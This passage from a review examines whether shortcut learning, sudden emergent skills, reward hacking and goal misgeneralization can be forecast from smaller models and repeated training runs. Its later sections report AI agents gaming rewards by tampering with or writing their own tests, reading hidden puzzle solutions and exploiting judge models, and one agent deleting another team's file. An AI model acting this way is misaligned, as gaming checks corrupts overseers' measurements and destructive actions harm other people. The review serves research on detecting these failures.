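OPT models improved on HANS as they grew but stayed near chance on PAWS, so a developer who tested only on HANS would report that larger models relied less on the word-overlap shortcut. Even the improvement on HANS is uncertain, because the reported spread for the three larger models was six to eight points, about as large as the whole gain from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. In the OLMo2 family, the middle model did worse than the smallest on all three datasets, so a forecast based on those two models would have been badly wrong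 for the largest.

To remove the influence of ID accuracy, which tends to raise scores on every test at once, Boglioni and colleagues saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and fitted a curve f that predicts accuracy on OOD test set d from ID accuracy. The remainder for each copy is

e_d = accuracy on d − f(ID accuracy).

This resembles effective robustness, applied within a single model's fine-tuning. They then calculated the partial correlation for each pair of test sets, which is the correlation between the remainders. If copies that do unusually well on HANS also tend to do unusually well on PAWS, the correlation is positive.

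Scores on the same two test sets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and the correlations did not get stronger with size. Because the copies come from the same fine-tuning runs, the method cannot show whether separately developed models that resist one shortcut also resist others. But the results are evidence against treating a good score on one test as a sign of general robustness.

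One likely reason is that a model has a separate reliance r for each cue, and different cues are misleading in each test set. After controlling for ID accuracy, the remaining differences depend largely on these values of r, which need not change together. Two tests of the same cue can also differ in other ways, such as how unusual their sentences are, so a model may rely on word overlap in one but not the other.

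### Regularities across model sizes

Some aspects of shortcut learning look much the same in small and large models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied more than 1,400 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each copy gave to a word with simple statistics: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding one to four words, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

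Every model's predictions first matched overall word frequency most closely, then the frequency of word pairs, then that of longer sequences. The simple statistics together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities. This is encouraging for forecasts because small models seem to show which heuristics a large one will learn and in what order.

This result is less helpful for predicting how far a large model will rely on simple statistics. The larger models moved further away from the simplest statistics by the end of training, so the final balance changed with size even though the order did not. The test words also came from ordinary sentences, where word frequency is usually a good guide. A model could match the statistics closely on such text and still differ from a smaller model on the rare sentences where the statistics are misleading.

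Other evidence suggests that errors from spurious associations can persist as models grow. For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random. They trained models on some of these people and taught the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people.

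As ρ increased, the models refused less often when asked about people absent from their training data, and recalled less about people who were in it. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million. This makes sense for the absent people, since a larger model still cannot recall a fact that was never in its training data, and the surname is the best remaining clue. The worse recall for people in the training data is more surprising, because extra capacity might have been expected to help.

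Wang, Dong and colleagues call these errors immune to scaling, but the small models they tested span only a tenfold range in size, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They also examined current systems, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the models were more confident when the names in a question and in their answer often appeared together on Wikipedia. This shows a similar problem in large models, but this test did not compare different sizes within a family.

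Frontier models also pick up accidental cues from the later training that turns them into assistants. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the correct sum 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the right answer, apparently because the form of the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Their automated search for such misplaced contradictions succeeded in 52% of its final attempts on Haiku, 39% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 9% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. For answers that put user instructions ahead of obvious distress, the rates were 12%, 91% and 39%. Because the search was designed to find failures, these rates overstate how often users would meet them. The first set of rates falls as capability increases, while the second rises and then falls, so the two behaviors show no shared direction of change across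 the three models.

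## Repeated training runs and sudden jumps

Most of the trends with size described so far come from one or a handful of trained models per size. Two runs of the same recipe can differ because the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. If chance partly decides whether a model relies on a shortcut, a jump in reliance between two sizes may reflect chance as much as size. The same question arises in a dispute over why language models seem to gain some abilities suddenly.

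### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Accuracy typically stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring can create the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument as being that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump, while the loss or the probability of each piece of text improves smoothly. For example, if a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right independently with probability q, it gets the whole number right with probability q¹⁰. This is 0.1% at q = 0.5, 11% at q = 0.8 and 60% at q = 0.95, so steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden new skill.

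Some jumps remain even with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored saved copies of models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, by accuracy, by the probability given to the right choice, and by the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three improved sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

If the scoring method causes a sudden jump in an ability, a developer can switch to a continuous measure and extrapolate from small pilots. But if the ability really begins at some size, pilots below that size give little information for forecasting it.

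### Hundreds of runs at each size

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* offers a third account, in which each run either learns the skill or fails to, and the probability of learning it changes gradually with size. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on two tasks. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and counts from one to the other. Training sequences had at most 30 numbers and test sequences had 60. In the addition task, training examples had up to 35 digits and test examples had 40. The researchers varied width and depth separately, using 250 seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition.

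On the counting task, accuracy jumped suddenly with model size for one selected seed and rose almost in a straight line for another, with the same data and settings. Reusing a seed at a larger size produces an unrelated set of initial weights, so the points on a one-seed curve are independent draws, as are those on any scaling curve with a single run per size.

At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy on the longer sequences and one with low accuracy. On addition, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where successful runs first appeared. The two clusters appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. On counting, no one-layer model succeeded at any width, although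 all were nearly perfect on sequences of the trained length. So there seems to be a minimum size for success, as proponents of emergence claim, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

The researchers also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. Their continuous measure takes the highest loss on any single token (a piece of text, here part of the answer) and averages it over the test sequences:

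error = average over sequences of (maximum over tokens of loss).

They used the maximum because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, and an average over digits would hide the error. The addition runs still formed two clusters. The counting runs separated less clearly, and the failed ones formed a broad bump in a long tail of high losses.

### An average that falls while successful runs improve

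When the researchers widened the counting models at a fixed depth, average accuracy fell and then recovered. The average for runs above 50% accuracy rose throughout. Write p for the share of successful runs, and m₁ and m₀ for the average accuracy of successful and failed runs. Then

average accuracy = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

In an invented example, m₁ rises from 80% to 90% while p falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and m₀ stays at 5%. Average accuracy falls from 65% to 47.5%, even though successful runs have become more accurate. The comparison makes successful runs look slightly better than they are, because a run that drops below 50% leaves the group and stops lowering its average. The U-shaped benchmark trends in large language models could have a similar cause, but one model per size is not enough to tell.

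### Repeated runs of language models

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated this with Qwen2.5, a family of public models. They randomly reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 reinitialised models per setting, although their appendix gives 20 per mixture for one set of results with the larger model.

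When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above chance (25%). Above 20%, every model scored around chance or better. At the 10% setting, the distribution of loss across models also had more than one peak for MMLU answers but only one for the training text, so the split does not reflect how well the models trained overall.

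The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around chance or better with 10% MMLU questions. The researchers attribute this to size, but they trained these models for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for only two, so the extra training could explain some of the difference. The 80 models shared most of their starting weights, so fully independent runs might vary more.

Independent runs of small language models show a similar pattern. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten seeds of Pythia, a public model family, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models passed at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller ones never did. In each run that succeeded, the skill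 appeared abruptly, at a point in training that varied with the seed and came earlier on average in larger models. They then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and copied them into the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the jump reflects a change inside the model and not only the way it was scored.

### Whether a failed run has learned a shortcut

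All of these experiments measure whether a skill generalizes beyond the training examples. Applying the results to shortcuts requires assuming that the failed runs learned a shortcut. The failed Qwen models had simply not relearned the answer format, and the counting and addition experiments did not identify a misleading cue.

One experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* does involve a known shortcut. The model turns statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the shortcut moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules work on every question in the training data. On the out-of-distribution test, the correct rule scores 100% and the shortcut scores 0%.

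With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70%, and few applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% but some scored 0%. A developer who extrapolated from the three-layer average would expect a larger model to perform better. That is right for most runs, but the developer would have no warning that some would adopt the shortcut completely.

Models can also fail on this task because of memorisation. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 seeds on each of several versions of the data, and all of them reached 100% ID accuracy. When the data included enough varied sentence structures, runs whose OOD accuracy stabilised had learned either the correct rule or the shortcut, while other runs swung between the two until training ended. When many of the training sentences shared fewer than five structures, models applied the correct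 rule to structures they had seen and failed on new ones. A low OOD score from such a model would reflect memorisation rather than shortcut use.

A failed run can also follow a shortcut that nobody was looking for. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. On in-distribution (ID) data, a model could succeed by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. All the models had at least 99% ID accuracy. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, most models followed one of these two rules, but a few judged a string by its first bracket alone. That rule would fail on half of the negative ID examples, so these models must have used something else on ID data, and no test of their ID answers could have revealed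 the first-bracket rule.

### A hundred BERTs with the same ID accuracy

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports the best-known test on ordinary text. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. They used HANS to test every run for the word-overlap shortcut.

| Test examples | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
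|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (ID) | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these: misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Of these: passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The premise holds fairly well here. If the unusual sentences alone had caused the errors, the models should have done badly on both kinds of pair, but every run did well where overlap helped. As in the cow and camel calculation, reliance r is accuracy where the shortcut helps minus accuracy where it misleads, and it ranges from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. This range does not show up in the ID scores. The seed made little difference on passive sentences, where almost every run failed.

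These runs were spread over a wide range and did not fall into two clear groups by accuracy. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found groups in the same 100 models by comparing their weights. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they averaged the weights in different proportions and measured the ID loss L of each mixture. The barrier between the models is

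max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)],

where α runs from 0 to 1. A high barrier means that mixtures perform much worse than either model. Using the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models, Juneja and colleagues found two groups with low barriers inside each group and high barriers between them.

The smaller group relied on word overlap. The larger group did better on those examples but tended to use another shortcut, treating any complete clause inside a sentence as implied by that sentence. For example, these models would label "The artist slept" as implied by "If the artist slept, the actor ran." *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) calls the runs that did better on word overlap "generalizing" models, but the label applies to only one kind of test, since a run that avoids one shortcut may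 have adopted another.

The groups are also less distinct than they would be if each followed a separate rule. Models near the edge of the better group behaved somewhat like the other group, and in-distribution accuracy differed between the groups. In a second task, identifying duplicate questions, models near the centre of their group became more firmly part of it as training continued. Longer training would therefore not fix a model near the centre of the worse group, but a developer might be able to detect the problem early.

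Some heuristics appear whatever the seed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine training runs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that varied the seed, the data order or the initial weights. At one stage of training, all nine models tended to copy a repeated name when another name was correct, and accuracy averaged 27.7%, below chance. Since this heuristic appeared in every run, a single pilot run would have been enough to find it.

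### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain when the seed should affect whether a model uses a shortcut. If using the shortcut raises ID accuracy, the training objective favours it, and similar runs should share the defect. But if models with and without the shortcut do equally well on ID data, the objective favours neither, and arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one training produces. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with similar ID performance, and find that these models can behave very differently outside the ID data.

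They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, infections grow at 0.4 per day if β is 0.5 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.6 per day and D is 5 days. But at the peak, 48% of the population is infected in the first case and 30% in the second. Collecting more early case counts would not help determine which pair of values is right.

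Real networks show the same ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ImageNet and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The accuracy of these copies varied less than that of the ResNet-50s on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but more on images with altered contrast, at 1.9 points compared with 0.8 for the ResNet-50s. So more scale and data did not consistently reduce the variation. Networks that differed only in their seed also varied widely in OOD accuracy on Camelyon17.

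McCoy and colleagues kept BERT's pretrained weights fixed and suspected that repeating the pretraining would add variation. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining a larger BERT five times and fine-tuning each copy 20 times. Results on HANS varied with both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seed, and their rank correlation with in-distribution accuracy was only 0.07. D'Amour and colleagues also used a sentence-similarity task to compare each model's gender associations for occupations with the share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although all the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task itself.

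### How many runs would reveal a shortcut

If a fraction p of runs adopts a shortcut, the probability that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each training run independently has a probability p = 5% of showing the shortcut, the chance that three runs all miss it is 0.95³, or 86%. A developer needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once, because 59 is the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

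| Share of runs that adopt the shortcut | Chance that three runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

Three training runs that avoid the shortcut are weak evidence that it is rare. Even if 63% of runs adopted it, all three would avoid it about 5% of the time. Measuring how this share changes with model size takes many more runs. Reliably distinguishing a share of 5% at one size from 10% at another takes more than 400 runs at each size.

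The calculation assumes independent runs, but runs that fine-tune the same pretrained model are not independent. If pretraining determines whether a model adopts the shortcut, the 100 models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned from five pretrained models count as only five draws, which would miss a 5% outcome 77% of the time. Pilots on small models can also underestimate how much larger models vary. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. After allowing for the limited size of the test set, the estimated standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. These figures are for ID accuracy, not shortcut reliance, but they show that the spread between runs can grow with model size.

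### Forecasting the probability and the performance

When runs fall into clusters, the average accuracy may not match that of any actual model. If 95% of runs score 90% under a shift and 5% score 10%, the average is 86%. A training recipe whose runs all score 86% has the same average but far less risk. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* recommends predicting both the probability of success and how well successful runs perform. For shortcuts, a developer also needs to predict how badly the failed runs perform, since that determines the harm.

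Forecasters need to fit a separate trend to the probability that a run adopts the shortcut. If 40% of pilots with 10 million parameters adopt it and 20% of those with 100 million do, the odds fall from 0.67 to 0.25. If the odds fall by the same factor again, the share at 1 billion parameters will be about 9%. With 80 runs at each pilot size, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 3% to 23%, even assuming that the odds keep falling at the same rate. The pilots must also be large enough for both outcomes to occur. In the question task, a developer who trained only three-layer models would have seen no shortcut runs.

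The developer will probably train the large model only once, so even an exact probability would leave the result of that run uncertain. A forecast of 9% can help the developer decide whether to change the data before training, but only a test of the finished model can show which outcome occurred.

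## Proxy goals in reinforcement learning agents of increasing capability

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more. If it learns to pursue something that was only correlated with success in training, that shortcut has become a proxy goal. Unlike a classifier, which makes mistakes where a shortcut misleads it but has no influence on how common those cases are, the agent may steer into situations where pursuing the proxy goal does not achieve the intended one. A more capable agent can do this more effectively.

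### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a reward is misspecified when it ranks some outputs differently from the developer's true objective. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a reward worsens performance on the true objective. For example, a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests.

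A correct reward can also fail to determine which goal an agent learns. If a coin always lies at the right end of a video-game level, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that stay capable under a distribution shift but pursue the wrong one of two such goals.

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization need different tests. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward, while an agent that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward scores badly on it once conditions change. A developer can therefore detect goal misgeneralization in pilot agents by moving the coin and measuring the existing reward, but detecting reward hacking requires a separate measure of the true objective.

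### Sudden falls in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, then scored them on a true reward not used in training. They varied the width and depth of the agents' networks, changing the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Environment | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
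|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy reward favours a high average velocity. Agents with small networks merged and slightly slowed the cars behind them, while agents with large networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down.

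Stopping a merging car can raise average velocity while also raising average travel time. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 highway cars and the merging car all travel at 18 metres per second if it merges, but the 20 highway cars travel at 20 metres per second if it stops. Stopping raises average velocity from 18 to 19 metres per second. But if the stopped car takes ten minutes to cover a kilometre, the average time for that kilometre rises from 56 to 76 seconds.

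Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for when an agent's behaviour changes qualitatively at a certain size, and the proxy reward rises rapidly while the true reward drops.

They also varied capability in three other ways. When traffic agents could choose their acceleration more precisely, proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell. Increasing the amount of random testing for infection gave the pandemic agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, whereas larger networks had not lowered it with the same flawed reward. Pilots that vary only in size could therefore miss a problem that appears with longer training.

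Some of these failures are more debatable than the stopped car because they depend on what the researchers counted as the true reward. The larger pandemic agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It scored worse because the true reward also included the political cost of acting before infections were visible. In the insulin task, the true reward was the patient's expected cost. The larger agent used more insulin but reduced medical risk, and many patients would prefer it.

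### Why weaker agents gave no warning

In a simple model, true reward can collapse without any earlier decline. Suppose that an agent of capability k gets a proxy reward of 10 + k from the intended strategy and 5 + 2k from an exploit, and uses whichever gives the higher proxy reward. The intended strategy's true reward equals its proxy reward, and the exploit's true reward is zero. Agents with k from 1 to 4 use the intended strategy and get true rewards of 11 to 14, so a straight line fitted to these rewards predicts 16 at k = 6. But the agent with k = 6 uses the exploit, so its true reward is zero. Its proxy reward is 17, close to the 16 predicted from the less capable agents.

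The pilots' results contain no information about the exploit because none of the pilots used it. Checking that the proxy and true rewards agree does not solve this, because their correlation reflects only the strategies an agent already uses. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes for each agent, once early in training and once at the agent's highest proxy reward. It was usually positive, even for agents that hacked the reward, and was negative only for the highway task with the velocity reward.

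A low rate of cheating may also mean that the agent could not find the exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word puzzle in a file system, at six levels of difficulty, and ran each model 30 times per level. Two models read the solution in every run at the easiest level and in none at the harder ones. A developer who had tested them only at the harder levels would have wrongly concluded that they do not cheat. Giving the pilot models an easy exploit is a better test of what they would do if they were more capable.

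Differences between seeds may explain some of the suddenness in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. They nevertheless conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch reward hacking, and suggest comparing the large agent with a smaller one that people have checked. Their detectors measured how far the two agents' choices of action differed. The best detector told a problematic agent from an acceptable one 88.9% of the time on one task, where guessing would give 50%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one other task. Each task had only 10 to 23 agents, so these figures are imprecise.

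### Smooth curves for learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found much more regular behaviour in language models. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the true reward would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model.

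They then optimised a policy against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the initial policy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, the gold reward R, measured from the initial policy's score, followed

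R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β the later loss, and their values differ between the two methods. Gold reward rises at first, then falls while the proxy score continues to climb. Gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

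Gao and colleagues varied the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the policy at 1.2 billion. For best-of-n sampling, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of reward-model size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A developer could therefore use smaller reward models to estimate the constants for a larger one and predict the highest gold reward a policy would reach when optimized against it.

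The forecast for reinforcement learning is sensitive to small errors. If α/β is 4, the peak is at d = 20. Overestimating β by 10% moves the predicted peak to d = 14, which is 30% too early. The same error moves the predicted peak for best-of-n sampling by only 9%.

The researchers also made one real advance prediction. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000, which raises the upper end of the tested range of d from about 2.4 to 3.2. This tests extrapolation to more optimisation, not to larger models. The size trend also has a lower limit. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters were barely better than chance and did not fit the trend, so the researchers excluded them.

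*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

### Smooth and abrupt cases compared

Gao and colleagues mostly enlarged the reward model, which made the measure of success more accurate, while Pan and colleagues kept a flawed reward fixed and enlarged the agent. The smooth trends that Gao and colleagues found therefore don't directly address what happens when a developer scales up an agent.

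Gao and colleagues compared two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend or rule out a threshold above 6 billion parameters. The researchers also warn that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

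Averaging may also explain some of the smoothness. The gold reward is an average over many prompts, and if an exploit becomes worthwhile at a different point for each prompt, the average declines gradually. In the highway task, by contrast, one decision about one car affects the whole result. Another possible explanation is that best-of-n sampling can only select answers the initial language model already produces, so it cannot reach a strategy far outside that model's usual behaviour. Neither study tested these explanations.

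### CoinRun and the moved coin

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization use CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested it with the coin at random positions. The agent still avoided obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

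An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the standard agent would seem to be pursuing the coin more than half the time.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation helped further. The incentive to learn the difference was tiny, because if an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time in those levels, it misses only about 0.9% of all coins. Large classifiers in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues memorised rare exceptions of this kind, but memorising them is presumably harder for an agent that trains on many thousands of generated levels.

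How much training levels must vary to keep an agent from learning a proxy goal depends on the environment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept using location as a proxy until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

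There seems to be no published measurement of how CoinRun goal misgeneralization changes with agent size. Langosco and colleagues varied the training levels. In follow-up work, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained 100 agents with different seeds, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one 3.5-million-parameter maze network, which pursued different goals in different contexts.

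Theory gives no clear prediction either. When the coin is always at the end of the level, training doesn't distinguish between getting the coin and reaching the end, whatever the agent's size. Moving the coin in a few levels would favor the right goal, and a larger agent might learn it sooner. A study of size would also have to separate goals from skill, since an agent that survives longer will touch more coins by accident. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by scoring agents on both the proxy goal and the true one, and checking that they perform well on levels where the two goals agree.

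### Reward hacking across model sizes

Recent experiments have varied the size of language model agents, and the results depend on the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using a weak model to check their answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria the checker newly credited, the share rejected by a reference panel of models began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. The larger models did better on the true measure, the panel's scores, but exploited the checker about as much as the smaller ones.

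*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that larger models peaked in quality earlier in training under one kind of reward but not another. The study trained Qwen3 models to write stories, with a 4-billion-parameter judge choosing the better of two stories and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge rating quality. When the smaller judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the story-writing models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their highest quality near the end of about 460 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter model around step 130. The largest model had the highest peak, so a developer who forecast only peak quality would miss its early decline. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger models reached higher quality.

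The early peak seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Their larger policy moved less in each training step, so it would have peaked after more steps, which is the opposite of the result for stories. But the two studies used different reward models and training methods, and Raychev and colleagues do not average over seeds. They suggest that larger writers may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but do not claim to have shown it.

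*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked less. The best combination of reward, data and size, which used a model with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. At that size, a reward based only on outcomes still pushed models in the wrong direction on average.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, made the most direct forecast from a small model to a larger one. Their Qwen3 models solved programming problems and could earn full reward by writing their own tests. The aim was to predict the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack the reward. For each problem, the simulator keeps a set of probabilities, S, that the model's answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It then repeats two operations:

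1. Draw a batch of answers, B, from the current probabilities for the problems scheduled at that step.
2. Update the probabilities for every problem, in simplified form as S_new ∝ α(B) × S + β(B).

The function α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the function β spreads a hack that earned reward on one problem to others. Deng and colleagues fitted both functions to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes, which differed in the order of problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate.

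The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predicting it from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varies widely between runs. One recipe contributed an error of zero to both figures, probably because no run reached the threshold before training ended. Excluding that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The model's hacking rate before training predicted onset poorly, since some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach the threshold.

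This forecast succeeded on an easier problem than the one Pan and colleagues describe. The researchers knew the loophole in advance, could detect its use, and sampled 1,024 answers per problem from the larger model before training it. The forecast also spans only one increase in model size, of about sevenfold. A simulator fitted to known hacks cannot predict a strategy that only the larger model discovers.

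### Comparisons between products

Comparisons across model families are much weaker evidence about the effect of size than comparisons within one family. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of good and reward-hacking answers. The 20-billion-parameter model, from the InternLM2 family, did worse than a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model in most categories. This result does not contradict the smooth trend that Gao and colleagues found, because their reward models shared an architecture and training data.

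Task differences can also hide or reverse a trend. In *SpecBench* (2026), models with higher general ability hacked less on long programming tasks. But the severity of the worst cases, measured at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. Developers tend to give stronger models longer tasks, so hacking could become more common in practice even if it declines on any given task.

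The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 commercial and open models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a file that another team was using.

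These figures can't establish a trend with size, because the products also differ in training data, rewards, safety training and release date, and developers seldom publish parameter counts. The same problem applies to models from one company. Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but we can't separate the effect of size from that of training using those two numbers alone.

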